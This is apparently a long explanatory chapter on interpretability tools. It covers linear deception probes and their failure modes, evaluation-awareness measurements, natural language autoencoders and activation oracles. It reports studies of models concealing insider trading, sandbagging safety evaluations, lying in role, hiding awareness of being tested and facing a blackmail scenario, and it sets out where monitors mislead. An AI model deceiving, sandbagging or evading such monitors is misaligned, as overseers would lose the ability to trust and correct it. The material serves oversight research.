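Editing a piece by hand is a more practical test of its meaning. Bushnaq and colleagues chose one that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley. They changed its write direction to favour the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. They had to know what the piece reads and writes, but they didn't have to retrain the model.

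Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, extended parameter decomposition to Qwen-3-8B, a model more than 100 times larger. They tie each piece of the weights to the activation features it reads or writes, which rules out many possible ways to split the weights. It also means a person probably has to interpret those features before naming a piece.

### How long people took to read the parts

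Of the studies that produced these circuits, only OpenAI's gives a figure for human time. Gao and colleagues spent roughly one researcher-day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. That time included removing leftover nodes by hand and testing their descriptions. The work took longer than the one to two hours Anthropic's researchers estimated for an attribution graph, probably because OpenAI's researchers wanted to account for every connection. Neither figure comes from an experiment that timed people on the same question.

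Shilov and colleagues don't report reading times, but they say that many behaviours have unclear boundaries and need manual inspection that is hard to scale. Korznikov and colleagues measured how well GPT-4o mini could use its own descriptions, not how much reading a person would save.

Bushnaq and colleagues didn't try to understand all 150 pieces in the princess circuit. The automatic labels for the pieces didn't show, for instance, that two pieces respond just after the first token of a text. For a circuit of 158 pieces that closes an angle bracket, they went through the attention pieces layer by layer and still couldn't work out what one of them was detecting.

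## A linear probe for deception

People name a probe before they train it, whereas they could name the six neurons for "an" only after reading the prompts on which those neurons mattered. For a probe, people choose a concept such as deception, write examples with and without it, label them, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. They then have to find out whether the probe's score tracks deception or something else that occurred alongside it in the examples.

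### Honest and deceptive instructions

One of the best-known deception probes comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and is described in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains that each training example combines an instruction with a simple factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale. Each statement appears twice, once with the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and once with "deceptive" in place of "honest".

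The researchers insert the statement as if it were the model's reply, then record the residual stream at one layer for each of its tokens. They leave out the last five tokens, so the text breaks off around "The blue whale is the", before it becomes true or false. The probe learns to predict which instruction the model received.

Both copies contain the same statement, so its topic and vocabulary can't predict the label. But the label records only which instruction the model received, not whether the model misled anyone. The instruction to pretend to be deceptive might also change activations related to playing a role or going against the model's training.

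Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tried other definitions. For a second probe, they wrote role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. For a third, they asked a single question, "Are you being deceptive?", and compared the activations for "Yes" and "No". They reversed the resulting direction from what one would expect because this gave better results.

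### Fitting the direction

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

Here x is the activation vector, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. This is logistic regression. Training looks for the w and b that minimize

−Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for the deceptive examples and 0 for the honest ones. There is usually also a penalty on large weights.

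A simpler method is to average the activations in each group and subtract:

v = (average of the deceptive examples) − (average of the honest examples)

*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) lists five ways to extract a direction for a concept, including this difference of means and logistic regression.

The two methods can give different directions even with two neurons and four examples. The deceptive examples in this table average (4, 3) and the honest ones average (2, 3), so the difference of means is (2, 0). Logistic regression might give w = (2, −2) and b = 0.

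| Example | Activations | Score from difference of means | w · x + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | (3, 2) | 6 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Deceptive | (5, 4) | 10 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Honest | (1, 2) | 2 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Honest | (3, 4) | 6 | −2 | 0.12 |

The second neuron has the same average in both groups, so the difference of means gives it no weight, and a deceptive and an honest example both score 6. Logistic regression separates the groups perfectly, based on whether the first neuron is more active than the second. With only a few examples, though, a pattern like this could easily arise by chance.

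### From a score to an alarm

Researchers usually measure a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen deceptive reply a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. The Apollo probe was trained on simple facts, but Natarajan and colleagues report that its AUROC was above 0.96 on tests in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation.

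Someone also has to choose the threshold above which the probe flags a reply, because an AUROC doesn't specify one. Suppose a researcher runs a probe on 1,000 ordinary, honest replies and sets the threshold so that only 10 of them exceed it. The probe will then wrongly flag about 1% of such replies. If one in 1,000 of a chatbot's replies is deceptive and the probe catches 90% of those, then out of 100,000 replies it will flag 90 deceptive ones and 999 honest ones. A person who reads the flagged replies will find that about one in 12 is deceptive.

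This calculation also assumes that the honest replies used to set the threshold resemble those the probe will score later. The Apollo probe sometimes gave high scores to completely honest replies, and follow-up work by Parrack and colleagues found that probes of this kind often flag fiction and role-play. A threshold set on factual questions could cause many more false alarms on a story-writing website.

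### When the topic predicts the label

Suppose a researcher collects deceptive replies from conversations about insider trading, and honest ones from conversations about gardening. The first neuron is active when the model is deceiving someone, and the second when the subject is money. The deceptive replies average (1, 4) and the honest ones (0, 0), so the difference of means is (1, 4). She sets the threshold at 8.5, halfway between the groups' average scores of 17 and 0.

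If she tests the probe on more replies from the same two sources, it will do very well. The third column of this table shows what happens with other combinations.

| New reply | Activations | Score with (1, 4) | Score with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about a share price | (1, 4) | 17 | 1 |
| Honest answer about a mortgage | (0, 4) | 16 | 0 |
| Lie about pruning roses | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Honest answer about pruning roses | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

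The probe flags the honest answer about the mortgage and misses the lie about the roses because it detects the topic of money instead of deception. If she adds equal numbers of honest replies about money and deceptive ones about gardening, the averages become (1, 2) and (0, 2). Their difference is (1, 0), which gives the scores in the last column.

Topic is easy to balance once someone has thought of it, but the format of the examples can cause the same problem. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, had to detect lies about science and history, which rules out a probe that only recognizes geography. But all the lies came from prompts that began by suggesting a fiction game, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognize the role-play prompt.

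Levinstein and Herrmann found a related failure in earlier probes for true and false statements. The probes misclassified negated versions of statements from the training data, when a probe that tracked truth should have reversed its answer.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also do well by memorizing. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to assign words one of 45 part-of-speech tags from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45, so that "dog", for instance, might always count as an adverb. ELMo can't have learned these random tags, so a probe can only get them right by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag.

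Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. These are percentages, with selectivity in percentage points:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger network is 0.1 points better at the real task, but it memorizes so well that we can learn little about ELMo from its accuracy. This is one reason to prefer linear probes. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe's accuracy on ELMo's second layer was 96.6%, slightly lower than on the first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4.

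The random tags are an imperfect comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task. A probe can therefore do the control task by memorization alone, which wouldn't be enough for the real task.

Researchers can design a control for whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when inserted elsewhere. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes beat the control probes by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1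 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned more than position.

Random word tags wouldn't have exposed a probe that detects money instead of deception. The topic is present in the activations, so the probe can detect it without memorizing anything, and it could have high selectivity while measuring the wrong thing. To catch the error, someone has to suspect that the probe is detecting the topic and test it on honest replies about money.

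### Information that the model may not use

Even a probe that detects the right concept doesn't show that the model uses that concept. Suppose a neuron is active exactly when the model has been instructed to deceive, but no later layer uses its output. A probe could detect the instruction perfectly, but ablating the neuron would not change the model's output.

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) are careful about this distinction. Their linear probes identified pairs of opposites, such as "happy" and "sad", with up to 98% accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B. They then removed the sparse autoencoder features that mattered most to the probe and measured how its answer changed. This shows which features the probe relies on. They didn't measure the effect on the model's predictions, so they make no claim about what the model relies on.

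A probe used as an alarm may not need to read activations that the model uses. It can detect deception from other activations as long as they remain correlated with deception in new situations, so the most important thing to test is whether that correlation holds.

### Testing on other kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues tested the Apollo method on ten data sets with Gemma 2 9B. The AUROC averaged 0.689. The probe scored 0.984 on a game in which the model was told to lie, but only 0.374 on part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. A score that far below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate honest replies as more deceptive than the deceptive ones.

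To find out what affects a probe's performance, researchers trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and selections of tokens. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, the layer for 2.7% and the choice of facts for 2.5%. The figure for the instructions was almost the same, 71.0%, with Llama 3.3 70B. So most of the difference in performance comes from how someone describes honesty and deception before fitting the probe.

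They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write pairs of instructions for particular types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies. With the best pair for each data set, the average rose to 0.797. But they chose the best pair after seeing the results on that data set, and the highest of many scores is partly luck. When they used separate examples to choose one probe for all ten data sets, the average was only 0.721.

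Probes trained and tested on the same data set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten data sets. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate honest from deceptive replies in each data set, although some of that information may be an irrelevant cue, such as the subject of money. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it. This is sensible, but it doesn't help detect kinds of deception that nobody has thought of.

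Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, is more optimistic. In the Gemma 3 family, probes had seemed to do worse on larger models. When he added examples in varied writing styles to the training data, the average AUROC on styles absent from training was 0.979 to 0.983 for both a 4-billion and a 27-billion-parameter model. He blames narrow training data rather than linear probes. His result is compatible with the results on the ten data sets, because a new style is a smaller change than a new kind of deception.

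### Role-play and disobedience

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) counted a model as lying when it plays a flat-earther and denies that the Earth is round, because the user receives the same false claim whatever the model's reason for making it. They identified lies by comparing the model's replies with what it says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. Someone who thinks that playing a role isn't lying would label the same replies differently and want a different probe.

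The dataset contains 8,916 replies from three models, written either as the assistant or in one of 15 roles, including a medieval physician and an astrologer. In the first test, each reply came after the instruction that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by detecting the role. In the second test, the true and false replies both came after the instruction to play the role.

A third test checked whether probes confuse truth with obedience. The model has to answer a question such as "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction about brackets, and the incorrect one, "[11]", follows it. These are results for Llama 3.3 70B, where an AUROC of 1 means that the probe rated every true answer as more truthful than every false one, and 0 means the reverse:

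| Probe | Own instruction | Same role | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Apollo, role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Apollo, "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| Cundy and Gleave, paired replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first probe stopped working when the label could no longer be inferred from the role. The role made little difference to Cundy and Gleave's probe, perhaps because they had trained it on a much larger collection of honest and dishonest replies to identical prompts. But their probe almost always gave a better score to the wrong answer when it was in the correct brackets. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that because developers train models to be honest, lying is usually also disobedient, so a probe can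 learn to detect disobedience instead.

They trained their own probe partly on questions where the instruction demands a false answer, so its perfect score on the last test is unsurprising, as they acknowledge. The 0.976 for roles is better evidence, since the training data contained no such roles. They still expect to find other confusions. On Gemma 4 31B, an older probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" did almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but scored 0.171 when both replies followed the same role.

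### Emotion and evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview

Developers already use probes to assess new models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's behaviour and risks, describes linear probes for emotion concepts. The researchers computed the probes from the model's activations on synthetic stories in which characters experience particular emotions. Steering the model along the probes' directions can shift its preferences and behaviour accordingly, which is evidence that the model uses what the probes detect.

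Anthropic warns that the probes respond to emotion concepts for any character, including the user or someone in a story. A high score for sadness may therefore mean only that the model is reading about a sad person. The company doesn't treat the scores as evidence for or against subjective experience.

In one test, researchers asked the model 450 questions about its own circumstances and had a second model rate the emotion expressed in the answers. The correlations between the probe scores and these ratings were between 0.18 and 0.46. In one answer, the model described "something that functions like resistance" and denied that this was distress. The second model rated the expressed emotion as low, but activations for concepts related to depression were two standard deviations above their average. These activations could reflect a hidden state, but the probe may simply have responded to the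 topic of the sentence.

The same difficulty applies to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card, reports that 83.0% of turns in Anthropic's behavioural tests showed no sign of awareness and 9.4% showed an unclear sign. Awareness appeared only in the activations in 6.5% of turns, only in the text in 0.8%, and in both in 0.3%. The summary attributes the 6.5% to "white-box probes", a term that may also cover other tools that read activations, such as those that generate sentences from them.

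If these figures are right, a monitor that read only the text would miss most of the clear cases. But in those cases the text also can't confirm that the probe is right. The model might merely represent the idea of a test because the prompt resembles an exam. In the card for its later model Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again reports significant rates of evaluation awareness that the model doesn't always put into words.

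### Probes against dictionary features

The features in a feature dictionary are supposed to correspond to concepts, so they may be a better starting point for a probe than the model's raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 data sets, for tasks such as spotting front-page headlines, recognizing basketball players and telling happy messages from others. For each task, they selected the features whose average activations differed most between the two classes of examples, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a logistic regression on those features alone. They compared these probes with five methods that use the model's activations directly.

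With plenty of balanced data, the study simulated a researcher who tries every method and keeps the one that does best on separate examples. The features did best on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them among the options slightly lowered the average result on the final test. The features didn't help when examples were scarce or one group was much larger than the other, and they did worse than ordinary logistic regression when some labels were wrong.

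A weak comparison can make the features look better. Features from the whole text outperformed ordinary probes that used only the last token 19.6% of the time. This fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also used the whole text.

Features also generalized less well to new kinds of text. A feature for mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French. It wasn't active on the French phrase, so a probe built on it couldn't have detected that phrase.

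A dictionary can still help someone who has no list of concepts yet, because it can reveal a difference that nobody suspected and so nobody would have trained a probe to find. For example, one task in the data was to tell human writing from ChatGPT's, and one of the best features for it was active mainly on punctuation. This led Kantamneni and colleagues to notice that ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

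However, they later found the same cue without a dictionary, by running the ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and seeing that it was most active on punctuation. So a probe can also reveal an unexpected concept if someone reads its top-activating examples. A dictionary's remaining advantage is that it can separate several candidate concepts that a probe mixes into one direction.

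The dictionary has a clearer advantage in a second case. One feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, but its output often differed from the labels in a well-known grammar data set. When three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, the majority classification differed from the label in 25% of cases. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature did considerably better than the ordinary probe, probably because the probe was trained on the wrong labels and the feature was not.

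### When a model supplies the concepts

In MIT News, one researcher compares searching for a concept among many features to sorting through a whole catch of fish. He likens the method he and his colleagues prefer to using bait for the right species. It needs as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of the method.

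At each layer, they train a nonlinear predictor f called a recursive feature machine. They then combine the gradients of its predictions from all n examples:

M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The concept's direction is the top eigenvector of M, the direction along which the predictions change most. Suppose the gradients for two examples are (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Their average is zero, but each contributes 4 to the top-left entry of M and zero elsewhere, so the method still finds the direction (1, 0). The procedure then repeats, using M to weight the differences between activations, and the researchers combine the results from all layers.

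The improvement over logistic regression depends on the task. When both methods combined all layers of Llama 3.1 8B to detect false answers to questions, the new method was 93.8% accurate and logistic regression was 93.5% accurate. When they used only the best layer and the probes were transferred to more general text, the new method reached 82.0% and logistic regression 71.0%.

*Science* published a later version of this work in February 2026. UC San Diego reports that the team identified and influenced 512 concepts in open models such as Llama and DeepSeek. GPT-4o supplied the concepts, and the researchers used generated training data, so a model did much of the preparation that people had done for the deception probes. This saves people from writing thousands of examples, but the generated texts may share patterns typical of the model that wrote them. If every generated text by a frightened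 speaker also had short sentences, the direction for fear would partly represent short sentences. Steering with it could still produce text that sounds frightened. To separate the two, someone would have to add calm texts with short sentences and frightened ones with long sentences.

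## Sentences generated from the activations of Claude Opus 4.6

Early, unreleased versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. Researchers didn't know the cause, so they couldn't train a probe to detect it. They instead used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of language models that turns an activation into a few lines of English and then tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method and this case.

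In one conversation, a user mentioned vodka in an English message, and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's explanations referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared. They suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

The researchers then searched the explanations for names of languages in five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. The explanations mentioned the language of the eventual reply early on and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. These mentions often came before any plausible cue in the prompt, so the researchers suspected the training data. If someone had translated prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, the model would have learned to answer some English prompts in Russian. The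 researchers looked for such examples in the training data and found them.

### Turning an activation into English and back

Both parts of an NLA start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with the activation in place of one token, and writes an explanation made up of a few short passages. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and produces a vector ĥ, its estimate of the original activation h. Training minimizes the reconstruction error:

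L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers first scale every activation to length 1. They report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation, so a reconstructor that always output the mean would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. If h is (0.6, 0.8) and ĥ is (0.8, 0.6), the squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the squared error averages 0.08 over all the activations, and always outputting the mean would give an average of 0.4, the FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.4 = 0.8.

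The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it affects the reconstruction error only through the words it samples. Each explanation it writes gets a higher reward when the reconstruction error is lower, and training makes explanations with higher rewards more likely.

An untrained copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text that broke off at random points and summarized what a language model would need in order to predict the next token. The verbalizer learned to write each summary from the activation at the break, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. After reinforcement learning, the NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

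The summaries also affect how the explanations sound. The prompt told Opus 4.5 to focus on what the model must be "thinking about", and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this wording is leading. The verbalizer therefore learned to describe a model's expectations by imitating Opus 4.5's guesses about them.

The loss compares only vectors, so it doesn't require the text to be true or to be readable English. A false sentence gets a higher reward than a true one if it brings ĥ closer to h. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers produced garbled text while the FVE went up. A penalty for moving too far from the warm-start verbalizer helps prevent this.

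The two models could also have developed a private code inside normal-looking sentences. To check, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Changing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse"

The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The explanation of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme before writing the second line. One way to test an explanation like this is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

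They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation. They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

Finally, they steered the model by adding this difference to its activation at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

When the steering strength α was 0.5 or higher, the model no longer wrote "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, instead of adding the difference, didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. It did work in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

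The edited text mentioned mice repeatedly, so the steering might have made "mouse" more likely regardless of what the model had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the explanations so that "reward" became "penalty" and steered with the difference. Odd answers became much more common. Making the word "penalty" more likely wouldn't explain this change. However, small changes to the prompt altered how often the model chose even numbers, and the result didn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public API.

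### Invented names and quotations

The explanation that mentioned the rabbit also quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which isn't in the prompt. This is a confabulation, a false or unsupported statement in a generated explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from explanations and compare them with the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations, and the false claims were usually related to the text. For example, an explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

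Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured how common this is in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. One judge model saw only the explanation and had to pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates. Another compared each claim with the text. These are percentages:

| Model under study | Right continuation | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
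|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0 | 92.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6 | 83.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0 | 76.4 |

An explanation can be mostly wrong and still useful, because the errors tend to be in the details. One text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation listed Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell instead. A reader would correctly learn that the text was giving someone's real name, but would get the name wrong.

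The last column may overstate the problem somewhat, because it counts anything that the text doesn't state or imply. That could include accurate statements about what the model expected to come next, although this explanation doesn't apply to the singer's name.

It is unclear whether more training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat, but when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. The two groups used different models and judges, so either result might be the exception.

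Lek and colleagues think the trouble is partly that the loss doesn't reward all useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. An explanation that narrows this to left or right is informative, but the average of those two directions is still zero, so the reconstructor can't make a better guess and the explanation gets no reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards explanations that help remove the noise. This limited the growth in confabulation and kept much of the gain in usefulness, although the reward still doesn't involve checking any claim against the text.

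*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) added such a check. During a short final phase of training, a judge model rewarded true claims and penalized false ones, which made the claims substantially more accurate. Using the same reward throughout training had taught the verbalizer to be vague. One explanation of a list of music genres became "Music listing involving release or artist context", which is hard to refute but of little use to a reader.

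### Reading for themes

Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), contrasts NLAs with older tools whose outputs researchers have to interpret, and claims that the new method "does speak for itself". It also warns that the explanations can be wrong. Anthropic's researchers read them for themes instead of individual claims, and try to confirm findings by other methods before fully trusting them.

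They also give more weight to a claim that recurs. In a test on the last ten tokens of each text, claims from the final token's explanation were more likely to be true if they also appeared in the explanations of earlier tokens. Relying on recurrence is sensible but not conclusive, because the same verbalizer generated all ten explanations from similar activations and could have repeated a mistake.

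In one test of Opus 4.6, a user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and told it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, which could look like deception. The explanations generated from its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and was reusing that answer. They referred to deception only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the conflict but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. An attribution graph supported the finding that the model had reused an earlier answer. It showed features for numbers ending in 91 before the tool call, and these influenced the reply more than the tool's result did.

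With a feature dictionary, a person or a labelling model has to find words for each feature. An NLA generates the words, so naming is largely automatic, but people have more to check. In the language-switching case, they had to notice that "Russian" was the theme that mattered, change the vodka to champagne, compare five conversations and search the training data.

Checking is harder when the claim is about what the model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know how often Opus 4.6 suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested. They took explanations at 50 random tokens of each response, had a model look for signs of this suspicion, and counted the whole response if it found any. Two researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the model on 97% of them.

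According to Anthropic, this method found signs of awareness on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. The percentages depend on the choice of 50 tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using them only for comparisons. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the method found awareness less often than it appeared in the model's written reasoning.

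The 97% agreement shows that the grader applied the researchers' standard, but not that the model believed it was being tested. Someone still had to decide, for example, that "consistent with swebench task format" counts as awareness. To check the measure itself, the researchers rewrote prompts to be more realistic, and it generally fell. It also rose when they steered the model towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away.

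### Asking about an activation

Activation oracles are language models that researchers train to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" after one or more placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, they add an activation v from the other model to the oracle's own activation h:

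h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, whichever layer it comes from. The oracle then answers in words.

An oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers, while an NLA learns mainly from reconstruction. Some of the oracle's examples are questions about a hidden instruction to the other model, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and some require the oracle to predict the tokens just before or after the ones it was given.

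Karvonen and colleagues tested an oracle on models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. Its training data included no activations from models with a secret.

An oracle's correct answer can still be misleading. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone, in which case its answer would show no more about the model than a reader could learn from the transcript. This objection applies less to the secret words because they can't be worked out from the prompts.

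The question can also suggest the answer. If someone had asked an oracle whether Opus 4.6 took the user for a Russian speaker, the oracle could have answered yes by guessing. The NLA's references to Russian are better evidence because nobody had prompted it with the idea, and before the investigation nobody would have known to ask. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked why a model had given a particular answer about electronic locks, gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

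### Words from the model's own output layer

NLAs and oracles both use a second language model to write the text, and that model can make things up. The logit lens gets words from an activation without a second model. A language model multiplies its last layer's activation by a fixed matrix W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies W to an activation from an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. This tends to fail in early layers, where the model represents things differently than in the last layer.

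In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced a correction called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of gradients. Here it records how a small change to each number in an earlier activation would change each number in the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The researchers averaged these tables over token positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J for each layer. The scores for an activation h are then

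softmax(W × norm(Jh))

where norm rescales the vector and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Suppose the last layer uses the direction (1, 0) for "rabbit" and (0, 1) for "table", but an earlier layer does the reverse. An activation h = (0, 1) in the earlier layer then means "rabbit", but the logit lens would give "table". If J swaps the two numbers, as the later layers do on average, Jh is (1, 0) and the Jacobian lens gives "rabbit".

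Averaging over many prompts should identify what an activation generally disposes the model to say, now or later, rather than just its effect on one sentence. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five while introspecting, the top-ranked words included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. The paper compares such representations to a shared workspace that the model uses for deliberate reasoning, but takes no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

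The lens only ranks tokens, so it can't produce a made-up quotation about a white jacket, but it leaves more for people to interpret. It might rank "Russian" highly for the user who mentioned vodka, and a person would then have to decide whether the word referred to the user, the drink or the coming reply. In its basic form, the lens also finds only concepts that have a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers.

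### Identifying an activation and explaining it

An NLA's full sentences appear to settle what a single word leaves open. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the method gives no reason to believe that part of the sentence. Their argument has five steps:

1. The test of an explanation is how accurately the reconstructor can recover the activation from it.
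2. To pass, an explanation has to identify the activation, but it doesn't have to describe correctly what the activation does.
3. A false account of what the activation does can therefore score as well as a true one, if its wording leads the reconstructor equally close to the activation.
4. An explanation is faithful only if the activation really plays the role that the explanation gives it, and testing this requires an intervention on the model.
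5. For hidden goals and unspoken beliefs, which are the main reason for building NLAs, a production model offers no known answer to check against.

They conclude that a good reconstruction score gives no support to an NLA's claims about why the model did something.

One example explanation is that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words may be enough for the reconstructor. If the rest were replaced with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as much as the new wording changed the reconstructed vector. An intervention could distinguish the two claims because they predict different behaviour. Researchers tested the "Texas" features in the Dallas example this way, by replacing them with California ones.

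Some evidence about confabulation supports step 3. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from explanations and found that reconstruction worsened most when the deleted claims were true. It also worsened more when they deleted related false claims than unrelated ones, so a false claim can help reconstruction if it is close enough. These claims were all about the text, and no one has run the same test on claims about the model's reasoning.

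Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the difference between identifying and discriminating by using the reconstructor to judge which of two explanations fitted an activation better. The activation's own explanation was judged the better fit in all 320 comparisons with explanations of other activations. But when it was compared with versions of itself in which one claim had been made false, it was judged the better fit only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is barely distinguishable from guessing. The experiment covers one NLA and 35 altered explanations. It also treats the original explanation as true, although many of its claims may already have been false. In those cases neither version of the claim was true, which would push the result towards 50%.

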